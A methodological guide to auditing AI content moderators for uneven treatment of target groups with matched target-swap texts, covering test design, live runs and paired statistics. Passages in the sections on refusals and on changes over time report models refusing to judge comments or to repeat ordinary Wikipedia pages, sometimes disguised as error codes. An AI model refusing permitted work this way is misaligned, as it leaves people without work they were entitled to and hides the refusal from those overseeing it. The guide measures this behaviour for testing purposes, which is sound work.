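Later researchers have tried to detect asymmetric pairs automatically. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each sentence was, and kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as probable as the original. The idea is that a stereotype about one group becomes less probable when another group replaces it. For example, a demand that Mexicans go back to their countries would pass with "Hispanics" but not with "women".

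The filter relies on how often people say something, which is a poor guide to how severe it is. Its result also depends on which version comes first. Suppose GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The lawyers overcharged me again" than to the same sentence about librarians. The filter then accepts a swap from librarians to lawyers and rejects the reverse, even though the pair of sentences is the same. Bauer and colleagues tried the method in Dutch, where it let through ungrammatical sentences and turned "coming out as female" into "coming out as young".

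Hartmann and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using 34 pairs of neutral terms and requiring that no term have a special connection with the rest of the sentence. They also reported toxic and non-toxic text separately. Building new toxic pairs, which they called "methodologically demanding", was beyond the scope of their project.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object to treating every difference between groups as bias. Their benchmark for language models has eight sets of 2,000 questions, and for half the questions in each set, the right answer distinguishes between the groups. One question asks whether it is more harmful to say that Africans take loans to buy food or that Europeans do, and the expected answer is Africans. They accept that this rests on a value judgement and ask benchmark builders to state theirs openly.

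To borrow the structure without sharing their values, a tester can put asymmetric pairs in a separate set and write down which version should score higher and why. That set can catch a fault that the main set misses. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that language models often do badly on such questions because they fall back on treating everyone equally, which is easier than working out which differences matter. Asking models to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results across ten models. A moderator with the same habit would give both versions of the newspaper sentence the same score, which would be a mistake if its rule covers conspiracy theories about a group.

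People still disagree about which pairs are asymmetric. Bauer and colleagues say that a fair model should find "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" equally hateful, because the sentences have the same structure and are equally negative. Wang and colleagues' reasoning implies that the first could be worse, because it matches a stereotype. When measuring enforcement, the choice should depend on the rule being enforced. HateCheck's definition protects national origin without ranking nations, so the pair belongs in the main set, even if one sentence does more harm. If a rule singles out stereotypes, the pair belongs in the separate set.

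### Templates, edited comments and model rewrites

The 480 texts come from templates. The alternative is to start from real comments and change the target, by hand or with a language model.

| Method | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | tight, since every target gets the same words | low, since most are short and make one point | low, since one sentence serves every target |
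| Real comments edited by people | good if editors change only the target | high | high, since someone edits every version |
| Real comments rewritten by a language model | loose until someone checks the changes | high | low for writing, more for checking |

Using a program to replace words from a list is cheaper than hiring a human editor. Fryer and colleagues compared this method with three others on 200 polite comments that mentioned Islam. A version counted as usable if human readers found it fluent, free of references to Islam, deserving of the same label as the original and reasonably close to it in meaning. The word list, which replaced Islamic terms with Christian ones, produced usable versions 84.5% of the time, compared with 62.3% for LaMDA (a Google language model), 33% for deleting the terms and 10.5% for Polyjuice (an editing model built on GPT-2).

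On other topics, the word list no longer did better than LaMDA. It succeeded 50% of the time for comments about Judaism, 50% for sexual orientation and 35% for transgender people, and LaMDA did about as well. The word-list figures come from only 20 comments per topic. Current language models write far better than LaMDA did, so they would probably beat these rates. But Fryer and colleagues only asked for versions that were not about the original group. A target-swap test has to name the new target, which makes it harder to write a version that reads well.

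The method also affects the size of the measured gap. Among the usable versions, Perspective's toxicity score fell by 0.08 on average after a word-list swap, 0.15 after a LaMDA rewrite and 0.17 after deletion. A likely reason is that the word-list swap compared Islam with Christianity, while the other methods often compared it with no religion. A figure for "bias against Muslims" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says what, if anything, replaced "Muslims".

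Real comments can also be unbalanced between hateful and harmless examples, which templates can avoid. Hartmann and colleagues made 25,738 pairs from templates and 9,190 from posts in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with hate labels. In HateXplain, 85% of the posts containing the minority-group terms they used carried a hate label, leaving few harmless ones. The effect of swapping the target also varied more between these posts than between templates, because the rest of each post interacted with the target. It is sensible to measure the gap with templates and then check whether it also appears in a smaller set of edited real comments.

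### Checking the pairs

People have to read the test comments, whichever method produced them. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label each of HateCheck's 3,901 draft sentences and mark any that seemed unrealistic. For 99.4% of the drafts, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. With five annotators per text, the 480 texts would need 2,400 judgements.

*MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to ten more languages, with three annotators per sentence, and found more disagreement. Language experts reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from annotators who hadn't followed the written guidelines. Somebody should therefore review a disputed sentence before discarding it.

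Severity is the hardest to check, because readers have biases too. If they rate "All Muslims are clowns" as harsher than "All Catholics are clowns", they may have noticed a real difference in meaning, or they may share the moderator's bias. Dropping every such pair could hide the gap the test is meant to measure. It is safer to ask readers narrower questions, such as whether the phrase has a special meaning for one target or whether the claim is true of only one, and to report the gap with and without the disputed pairs.

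Testers can check a template for hidden stereotypes by blanking out the target and asking readers to guess it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used this method on 500 posts that their filter had marked as stereotypical. Three of the authors tried to pick the original group from four options and were right 74.88% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If readers shown "All ____ are slow to admit a mistake" keep choosing the same target, the sentence isn't neutral.

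Each method also has typical faults:

- **Templates** often go wrong when some sentences exist for only some targets. HateCheck has 132 templates like this, mostly about slurs. On the full set, one model Wang and Song tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On the sentences that all seven groups share, its excess for black people was 3.6 percentage points. Counting the texts of each type for each target reveals the imbalance. Grammar is another weak spot, especially in languages like German, where the form of a noun depends on its role in the sentence.
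- **Word lists** miss indirect references and misread idioms. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" in a comment about headscarves leaves the headscarves behind. In Dutch, "to make someone black" means to discredit them, and one of the language models that Bauer and colleagues gave a list of group terms changed it to "make someone white", which means nothing. Searching the new version for names, places and customs linked to the old target catches many of the leftovers, but idioms need a fluent reader.
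- **Model rewrites** tend to change too much. Fryer and colleagues present as a success a comment in which LaMDA turned headscarves into yarmulkes and a Muslim woman into a Jewish man, which changes sex as well as religion. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, asked ChatGPT to make sexist sentences non-sexist, and it turned a dislike of female engineering teachers into having no preference. That was the task they had set, but the same softening would ruin a matched pair. A program that lists every changed word will expose both problems. ChatGPT also returned stock responses instead of some edits, so a tester should check whether the missing versions cluster around particular targets.

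When one version fails, the tester should remove all the matching versions. Röttger and colleagues rejected 22 of HateCheck's draft sentences but deleted 173, because they also removed every other sentence made from the same templates to keep the groups balanced. If readers decide that "Some universities are clowns" makes no sense, all twelve "some" versions of that sentence should go, leaving 468 texts, 39 for each target.

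## Running the test on a live moderator

Once people have checked the 480 texts, a tester sends each one to the moderator and saves the response. Only the target should differ between two matched calls. If the tester sends the texts about Norwegians on Monday and the ones about dentists on Friday, and the company updates its model on Wednesday, the effect of the update will look like an enforcement gap.

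### What to fix and record

| Setting | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model | Use a dated version if there is one, and save the version name that comes back with each response |
| Date | Finish within a day or two, and save the time of every call |
| Interface | Use the same route that the site's real comments take |
| Policy prompt | Keep the wording and the order of the answer options fixed, and publish the full text |
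| Threshold | Save the raw scores as well as the flags |
| Sampling settings | Use the site's own settings, or a temperature of 0 if it has none |
| Repeats | Judge every text at least five times |
| Order | Shuffle the texts so that all targets are mixed throughout the run |

Wang and Song give most of these details for their HateCheck test. They name the four models, the dates (24 and 25 September 2026), the cloud service and the temperature, and print the prompt. They also prompted each model for a confidence score from 0 to 1, since a general language model doesn't return one by default. These scores worked poorly for one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong verdicts. The share of repeated runs in which a model flags a text is probably a better measure of confidence.

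Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Even at 0, a model can give different verdicts on the same input, although it should always choose the most probable word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four models ten times each at temperature 0 and found rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. The likely cause is the way cloud services process many customers' requests together, though Ayyagari didn't test this. Both studies used models to judge chatbots' answers, so the rates may differ for comments.

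Even if only 5% of verdicts change between runs, about two of the 40 verdicts for each target would change, which could move its flag rate by five percentage points. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, which means 2,400 calls for the 480 texts.

### One comment per call

Putting 25 comments in one prompt is cheaper because the policy appears only once, but the verdict on each comment can then depend on the other 24. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models rate 2,000 social media comments for harm in random batches of 25, then shuffled the comments into new batches. Between 13% and 16% of the decisions changed. Trivial edits to the prompt, such as rewording the instruction, changed no more than 7%. Four larger models changed 8% to 15% of their decisions when the batches changed.

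Judging comments in batches can change a model's verdicts, but an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal this, because the models agreed with human labels about as well in batches as they did one comment at a time. Batching could still badly distort the results of a target-swap test. In an earlier run, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of comments targeting a race when it judged them alone and 35% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged more of them in batches. Repeating the batches doesn't fix this. On comments and on a second task, grading short answers, the majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the verdict on the same item judged alone in 8% to 18% of cases.

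When a model judges 25 comments in one prompt, its input for the twelfth verdict includes the other 24 comments and the eleven verdicts it has already written. Xie and Alanwar altered the other comments and the earlier verdicts separately, and each alteration changed decisions. Matched texts could make the problem worse. If "All nurses are clowns" and "All Catholics are clowns" are in the same prompt, the model may give them the same verdict because the comparison is obvious. A forum's real comments rarely come in such pairs.

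Some sites send several comments in one request, and a tester should then do the same, placing each test comment among ordinary ones. The discounted "batch" services that AI companies sell don't group comments this way, because each request still contains one comment. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 800 requests through Anthropic's batch service at half price and got the results in about 15 minutes.

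### Refusals to judge

Sometimes a model gives no verdict. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how heavily chatbots had moderated their answers, but the service blocked every attempt, citing safety reasons. Dropping such cases as missing data can change the result.

Suppose a moderator flags 12 of the 40 texts about dentists and passes the other 28. It also flags 12 of the 40 about Muslims, but passes only 18 and refuses to judge 10.

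| The 10 refusals | Flag rate, Muslims | Flag rate, dentists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dropped | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| counted as flags | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| counted as passes | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

When an AI moderator refuses to give a verdict, the refusal works like a flag if the site holds the comment for human review, and like a pass if the site publishes it. A tester should therefore report "no verdict" as a third outcome for each target, alongside flags and passes.

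Dropping refusals could bias the results, because they probably aren't random. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), models were asked to rewrite hateful posts politely, and the posts they refused were mostly more toxic than average. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusals to write toxic text varied with the group it was about. Refusals to judge may follow a different pattern, but it would be rash to assume they fall evenly across targets.

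Refusals are also easy to mistake for technical faults. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek sometimes refused by returning the same error code that a badly formed request produces. A script that retries after every error until it gets a verdict would lose those refusals, so it should save the first response to each request.

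Some missing verdicts are formatting problems. In one of Ayyagari's early setups, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable because the model answered in free text. Ayyagari then made the service return the verdict in a fixed format. A tester can do the same if the site being tested also uses a fixed format, but this might turn some refusals into verdicts.

### How much depends on the policy prompt

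Neumann and colleagues argue that giving a general model a site's rules doesn't determine how it will apply them. Human moderators learn a policy partly by discussing hard cases with each other and with the people who wrote it. A policy prompt has to replace those discussions with a single text, which the model may interpret differently from the community. They conclude that such models should only assist human moderators, and that anyone using one should test how sensitive its decisions are to the prompt. The paper states a position and reports no experiment, so evidence for its claims has to come from other work.

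DeepSeek Flash, one of the models Wang and Song tested, classed a threat to murder "that woman" as non-hateful. It did so even though the prompt included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which covers attacks based on sex. Its explanation was that the threat didn't target her as a member of a protected group, yet it classed the same threat as hateful for all six other groups. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that changing a prompt's format can change decisions on individual posts even when overall performance looks the same.

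A moderator's errors may depend less on how its policy is worded than on which letter stands for which answer. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) checked whether four models erred mainly by flagging harmless text or by missing harmful text, on three sets of examples each. Rewording the policy left the main type of error unchanged in 11 of the 12 combinations. Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four combinations, all from two models. These were small open models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

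A tester can run the main test with the site's exact prompt, then repeat it with a couple of rewordings and with the answer options swapped. If a 12-point gap shrinks to 2 points after a rewording, the gap depends on the prompt, and describing it as a fixed property of the model would be misleading.

### API and web interfaces

A chatbot's web page may not behave like its API, the interface for software, so testers who paste comments into the page to avoid writing a program may get different results. During one week in October 2025, Lipphardt and colleagues used both routes to send Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 100 sensitive questions and statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other offensive topics. One question was "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" Human annotators and two language models judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, for instance because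 it contained a refusal or warnings.

| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

All three found the web version stricter more often, but they disagreed widely about how often. The two human annotators, who also wrote the study, saw a difference in only 10 of the 100 Gemini pairs and 4 of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which rated each answer alone, got the opposite result for Gemini. It marked 89% of API answers as moderated, compared with 78% of web answers. The study therefore gives good reason to record which interface was used, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much the interface matters.

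It also measured how chatbots moderate their own answers. None of the 100 items required a model to judge someone else's comment, and the two routes might agree perfectly on that task. A site's moderator almost always runs through an API, so a test should too.

### Changes over time

Dai and colleagues built a system, AI Watchman, that repeats the same test every week or two. They chose 421 social issues, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. The system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page and records refusals. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of pages, GPT-5 1.2%, and DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

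When a model refuses to repeat a page, it is again refusing to write. Only OpenAI's moderation endpoint received the pages directly and judged them. It flagged 2.4% of them, usually for violence, including a page about Joe Biden's family that describes a fatal car crash. Even this test used encyclopedia articles, which are much more restrained than forum comments.

The system detected changes that nobody had announced. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, but just two pages accounted for that increase.

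Dai and colleagues sent a few pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each to check whether such changes were due to chance. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed in the regular run. A single run can therefore miss a refusal that happens most of the time. The endpoint's results, by contrast, were stable between published updates.

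This kind of monitoring is expensive with long articles. One run used about 18.8 million tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) and cost $150 to $210 on GPT-5. The 480 comments are much shorter. If the policy and a comment total 600 tokens, testing every comment five times would take about 1.4 million tokens, so a site could afford to rerun the test every month.

### Studying removal records instead

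Another approach is to count the comments a platform has removed. Removal records cover real comments and reflect the whole moderation system, including the user reports and human reviewers that a test of the AI moderator alone leaves out. But unequal totals don't show that the platform enforces its rules unevenly.

Imagine a forum that forbids all insults. Its moderator removes 80% of insulting comments and mistakenly removes 1% of the rest, whatever the target. In one month, people post 10,000 comments about nurses and 10,000 about dentists.

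| | Nurses | Dentists |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting comments | 200 | 1,000 |
| Insults removed | 160 | 800 |
| Other comments removed | 98 | 90 |
| Total removed | 258 | 890 |

The forum removes more than three times as many comments about dentists, but only because people insult dentists more.

Differences in severity can also make removal totals unequal when the moderator treats both groups alike. Suppose each group gets 1,000 insults, and the moderator removes 90% of harsh insults and 30% of mild ones. If 200 of the insults about nurses and 800 of those about dentists are harsh, it removes 420 about nurses and 780 about dentists. Equal totals can be just as misleading, since a moderator that removes 80% of 500 insults about nurses and 40% of 1,000 about dentists removes 400 of each.

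The best-known example of this problem concerns political bias on Twitter. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, summarises a *Nature* study he co-wrote. The study sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half for Trump and half for Biden. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, and the difference held whether fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A neutral policy against misinformation could therefore have produced unequal suspensions. The study doesn't rule out bias, and it concerns the users who post, not the targets they criticise.

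Sometimes a researcher can check one of these explanations. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes, in which users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts. Notes that users of differing views rated helpful appeared on 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. To see whether Republicans posted more, the researchers drew a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the" and found that Democrats had posted more. Posting volume therefore did not explain the gap, but this study too compared posts by who wrote them rather than by whom they targeted.

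The equivalent check for targets needs a random sample of all comments about each target, including those the platform removed. People would rate how insulting each comment is with the target's name blanked out, and the researcher would compare removal rates among equally insulting comments. Outsiders can rarely do this because they can't see what a platform has removed. Researchers auditing the streaming site Twitch avoided this problem by sending their own messages through its live filter.

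## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

Take the civility rule "Don't insult or demean anyone" again, which covers nurses and dentists equally. A tester runs 200 matched pairs about nurses and dentists through a site's moderator. In this invented example, the verdicts come out like this:

| | Dentist version flagged | Dentist version passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse version flagged | 90 | 46 | 136 |
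| Nurse version passed | 14 | 50 | 64 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

The moderator flagged 136 of 200 nurse versions (68%) and 104 of 200 dentist versions (52%), so the enforcement gap is 16 percentage points. It flagged only the nurse version in *b* = 46 pairs and only the dentist version in *c* = 14, so across all *n* = 200 pairs the gap equals (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 32/200.

Another 200 sentences would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

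SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √54.88 / 200 ≈ 0.037

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 to 23 points. If the tester treated the texts as two separate samples of 200 instead of as pairs, the interval would widen to 6.5 to 25.5 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a sentence that is harsh about nurses is usually harsh about dentists too, and subtracting one verdict from the other removes that shared harshness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same method for comparing two models on one set of questions.

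McNemar's test checks whether a split of 46 to 14 could easily be due to chance. If the moderator had no tendency either way, each of the 60 pairs with different verdicts would be equally likely to fall on either side. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 1024/60 ≈ 17.1. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The probability that it would produce a value of at least 17.1, called the *p*-value, is about 4 in 100,000.

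When few pairs have different verdicts, the choice of test version matters. For a split of 7 to 1, the formula above gives a *p*-value of 0.034, but the exact version gives 0.070. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios. They advise against the exact version because it misses too many real differences. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which gives 0.039 for the 7 to 1 split and never exceeded the intended 5% false alarm rate in their scenarios.

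### Four numbers from one table

The same 200 pairs produce several other figures that people report as the size of a bias:

| Measure | Formula | Value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in flag rates | (*b* − *c*) / *n* | 16 points | whether the flags were right |
| Flip rate | (*b* + *c*) / *n* | 30% | which target the moderator treats more strictly |
| Odds ratio from matched pairs | *b* / *c* | 3.3 | how often the verdicts differ at all |
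| Odds ratio from totals | (136/64) / (104/96) | 2.0 | which texts belong together |

If the tester had run 20,000 pairs and again found 46 whose verdicts differed in one direction and 14 in the other, the matched odds ratio would still be 3.3 and McNemar's statistic would still be 17.1. But the gap would be 0.16 percentage points, which few users would notice. Neither a small *p*-value nor a large odds ratio shows that a gap is big, so a report should lead with the gap in percentage points and its interval.

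The flip rate has a different problem, because some verdicts change even when the text doesn't. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, and its action differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. They show that the expected flip rate after a swap equals the average disagreement between identical runs plus the square of the swap's effect.

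Swapping the target raises the rate of disagreement between runs by only the square of the gap, which makes real effects almost invisible. Suppose a moderator flags a borderline sentence 60% of the time when it is about nurses and 50% of the time when it is about dentists. Two runs on the same text disagree 48% of the time for nurses and 50% for dentists, an average of 49%. Swapping the target raises that to only 50%, even though the gap is 10 points. A flip rate no higher than the moderator's ordinary inconsistency is therefore not evidence of even treatment.

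The difference in flag rates avoids this because random flips go both ways and tend to cancel. But real biases can cancel too, so that a moderator that judges insults more strictly when they target nurses, and sarcasm more strictly when it targets dentists, could have an overall gap of zero. This is a good reason to report the gap for each type of sentence as well.

### Errors by target

Once someone has labelled each text as allowed or forbidden, two rates describe the moderator's errors for each target:

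- false positive rate = allowed texts that the moderator flags / all allowed texts
- false negative rate = forbidden texts that the moderator passes / all forbidden texts

Suppose the rule forbids 100 of the 200 sentences and allows the rest. The totals of 136 and 104 flags could break down as follows:

| | Nurses | Dentists |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on 100 forbidden texts | 92 | 80 |
| Flags on 100 allowed texts | 44 | 24 |
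| False negative rate | 8% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 24% |

The 16-point gap is the average of two gaps. The moderator misses insults to dentists 12 points more often than insults to nurses, and it removes legitimate criticism of nurses 20 points more often than legitimate criticism of dentists.

These rates are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. Hartmann and colleagues, who audited five commercial services, add that comparing error rates between groups assumes the texts about each group are equally difficult. If one group's texts include more borderline cases, its error rates will be higher even if the moderator is impartial. Using matched texts largely removes this problem.

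With more than two targets, a tester can compare each one with the average of the others. Wang and Song do this for HateCheck's seven groups. For group *g*, the excess error is

Δ*g* = average over templates of (*e*(*t*, *g*) − average of *e*(*t*, *h*) over the other six groups *h*),

where *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 if it gets it right. They calculate it separately for hateful and harmless templates. The seven excess errors always add up to zero, so one badly treated group makes the others look slightly favoured. If a model misses 7% of the abuse of women and none of the rest, the excess is 7 points for women and about −1.2 for each other group. The original error rates should appear alongside.

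### Scores and thresholds

If the moderator returns scores, the simplest measure is the mean paired score difference, which is the nurse score minus the dentist score, averaged over all pairs. Hartmann and colleagues subtract the other way, using the majority group's score minus the minority group's, so a negative result in their work means that the minority term scored higher.

Research on swapped texts has mostly used scores. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) classified existing fairness measures and found that every measure based on swapped texts used scores, while 13 of the 16 that compared groups without swaps used decisions.

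Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, proposed four measures for cases with many possible replacements. They replaced a pronoun in each of 4,000 real online comments with the names of controversial public figures and scored the results. In the table, *f*(*x*) is the score of the original comment and *f*(*xₙ*) is its score with name *n*.

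| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreSens, for one name | average of *f*(*xₙ*) − *f*(*x*) over comments | rises and falls that cancel |
| ScoreDev | standard deviation of *f*(*xₙ*) across names, averaged over comments | which names score higher |
| ScoreRange | highest minus lowest *f*(*xₙ*), averaged over comments | everything except the two extreme names |
| LabelDist | 1 − (comments flagged both before and after the swap / comments flagged before or after), averaged over names | direction, and comments that pass both times |

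The toxicity model tested had a ScoreRange between 0.10 and 0.12 but a ScoreDev of only about 0.02. ScoreRange also tends to grow as testers add names, so it isn't comparable between a study with five targets and one with 125. LabelDist varied from 0.10 to 0.40 depending on the threshold. For the nurses and dentists, it would be 1 − 90/150 = 0.40, which looks far worse than the 16-point gap calculated from the same verdicts.

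Depending on the threshold, a small score difference can matter more to users than a large one. Take two pairs, one with scores of 0.42 and 0.38 and the other with 0.95 and 0.55:

| Threshold | Pair scoring 0.42 and 0.38 | Pair scoring 0.95 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | opposite decisions | both flagged |
| 0.50 | both passed | both flagged |
| 0.70 | both passed | opposite decisions |

The mean score difference is 0.22 at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.40, one pair gets different decisions because its scores differ by 0.04, while the other pair gets the same decision even though its scores differ by ten times as much. At 0.50, the moderator appears perfectly even. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025), an audit of four moderation services, found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 could make measured fairness better or worse. A tester with the raw scores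 can plot the gap at every threshold and mark the threshold the site uses.

Some measures, such as the area under the ROC curve that Hartmann and colleagues report, need no threshold. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It can miss a bias that shifts every score for one target equally. If a moderator added 0.1 to the score of every comment about nurses, the site would flag more of those comments, but their ranking and the area calculated from them would stay the same.

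### Finding the score at which flagging starts

A language model can return both a score and a verdict, and nothing forces it to use the same threshold for every target. It might flag comments about nurses from 0.45 upwards and comments about dentists only from 0.60. To find these points, a tester fits a logistic curve to each target's results:

probability of a flag at score *s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β*s*))

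The curve is S-shaped, and the fitting software sets α and β to match the observed verdicts. The decision boundary is the score at which the probability reaches 50%, *s* = −α/β. With α = −9 and β = 20, the boundary is 0.45.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, fitted such curves to six systems' verdicts on sentences about 125 groups. The general language models' boundaries varied by target. Mistral Large, for example, began flagging comments about Christians at about 0.4 and comments about Asians at about 0.5. Mistral's moderation endpoint used a single boundary of 0.629 for all targets, and OpenAI's used a single boundary of about 0.40.

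A model with a fixed boundary can still treat targets unevenly because, as Fasching and Lelkes point out, the bias may have moved to the earlier step where the endpoint assigns the score. Conversely, a model with a low boundary for one target isn't necessarily stricter about that target, because it may also give comments about it lower scores. Only the flag rates measure the size of a gap, though the boundary helps to locate it.

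The curve is also unreliable when nearly all of a target's verdicts are the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly everything that contained certain slurs, and the fitted boundary for those slurs was effectively zero. With almost no passes, there is too little data to estimate where flagging would begin.

### Why reused templates make the interval too narrow

The interval of 9 to 23 points assumes 200 independent pairs. But suppose the tester wrote only 20 basic sentences and made ten versions of each, using five wordings, each with "all" and with "some". If the moderator is stricter about nurses in one version of "slow to admit a mistake", it will probably be stricter in the other nine. The ten versions then contain less information than ten unrelated sentences would.

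The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of pairs per sentence and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten pairs and a fairly low correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is √2.8, or about 1.67, which widens the interval to roughly 4 to 28 points. At a correlation of 1, the 200 pairs would give no more information than 20 independent ones. Miller found that the correction made standard errors 3.05 times as large on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, and only 1.10 times as large on another.

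Resampling by template gets the right width without a formula:

1. Draw 20 sentences at random from the 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten pairs for each sentence drawn and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Sort the 2,000 gaps and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

Wang and Song calculate their intervals this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the same principle by resampling whole questions, each of which has six paraphrases. The method becomes unreliable with far fewer than 20 sentences, and a tester with spare time should write new sentences rather than reword old ones.

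A mixed model is the main alternative. It is a regression in which each sentence has its own starting level and its own gap:

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁*N* + *u* + *vN*

Here *N* is 1 for nurses and 0 for dentists, *u* is how readily the moderator flags that sentence in general, and *v* is how far that sentence's gap is from the average. A tester who leaves out *v* assumes that every sentence has the same gap, which makes the interval too narrow again. β₁ is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so the tester has to convert it back into points.

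A tester who runs the moderator several times on the same text should average the verdicts before comparing the two versions, rather than count each verdict as a separate text. Averaging removes some of the model's randomness but none of the uncertainty from the choice of sentences. In Miller's worked example, four answers per question halve the variance compared with one answer, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. General statistics packages can do all of these calculations, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library designed for paired and clustered results from language models.

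Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. The equivalent test for a moderator is to run the nurse texts twice and calculate the gap between the runs. If that gap is 5 points, something in the set-up is adding noise or drift.

### Swaps that the rule treats differently

So far the rule has required no gap. If it does require one, as it may for swaps between kinds of target, the tester can subtract it pair by pair:

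rule-adjusted gap = average of [(*y*₁ − *r*₁) − (*y*₂ − *r*₂)]

For each version of a pair, *y* is the moderator's verdict and *r* is the correct one, with 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. If the rule is clear, its wording determines *r*. Otherwise, trained human judges can set *r* by applying the written rule to every text.

Suppose the moderator flags 68% of comments about nurses and 52% of the matching comments about tax offices. The judges would flag 70% and 45%, because they read "anyone" as covering an office only when an insult plainly refers to its staff. The observed gap is 16 points and the required gap is 25, so the adjusted gap is −9. The moderator therefore distinguishes people from institutions less than the rule requires, though without the adjustment it would seem to overprotect nurses.

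The judges' 25 points are also an estimate. Calculating the adjusted difference for each pair and then resampling by template accounts for the uncertainty from the choice of sentences, but if there were only three or four judges, the tester should resample them too. The judges' own biases may affect the result, because they have to see the target to apply the rule.

An adjusted gap of zero can also hide errors, because the formula counts a wrongful flag as +1 and a miss as −1. Suppose a moderator wrongly flagged 20 comments about nurses, missed another 20 that broke the rules, and made no mistakes about tax offices. Its adjusted gap would be zero, so the report should also include the error rates for each target.

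### Many comparisons

Twelve targets form 66 possible pairs. If a tester compares all of them at the usual 5% level and the moderator has no bias, about three will still look significant. With 125 groups, there are 7,750 pairs and nearly 390 false positives.

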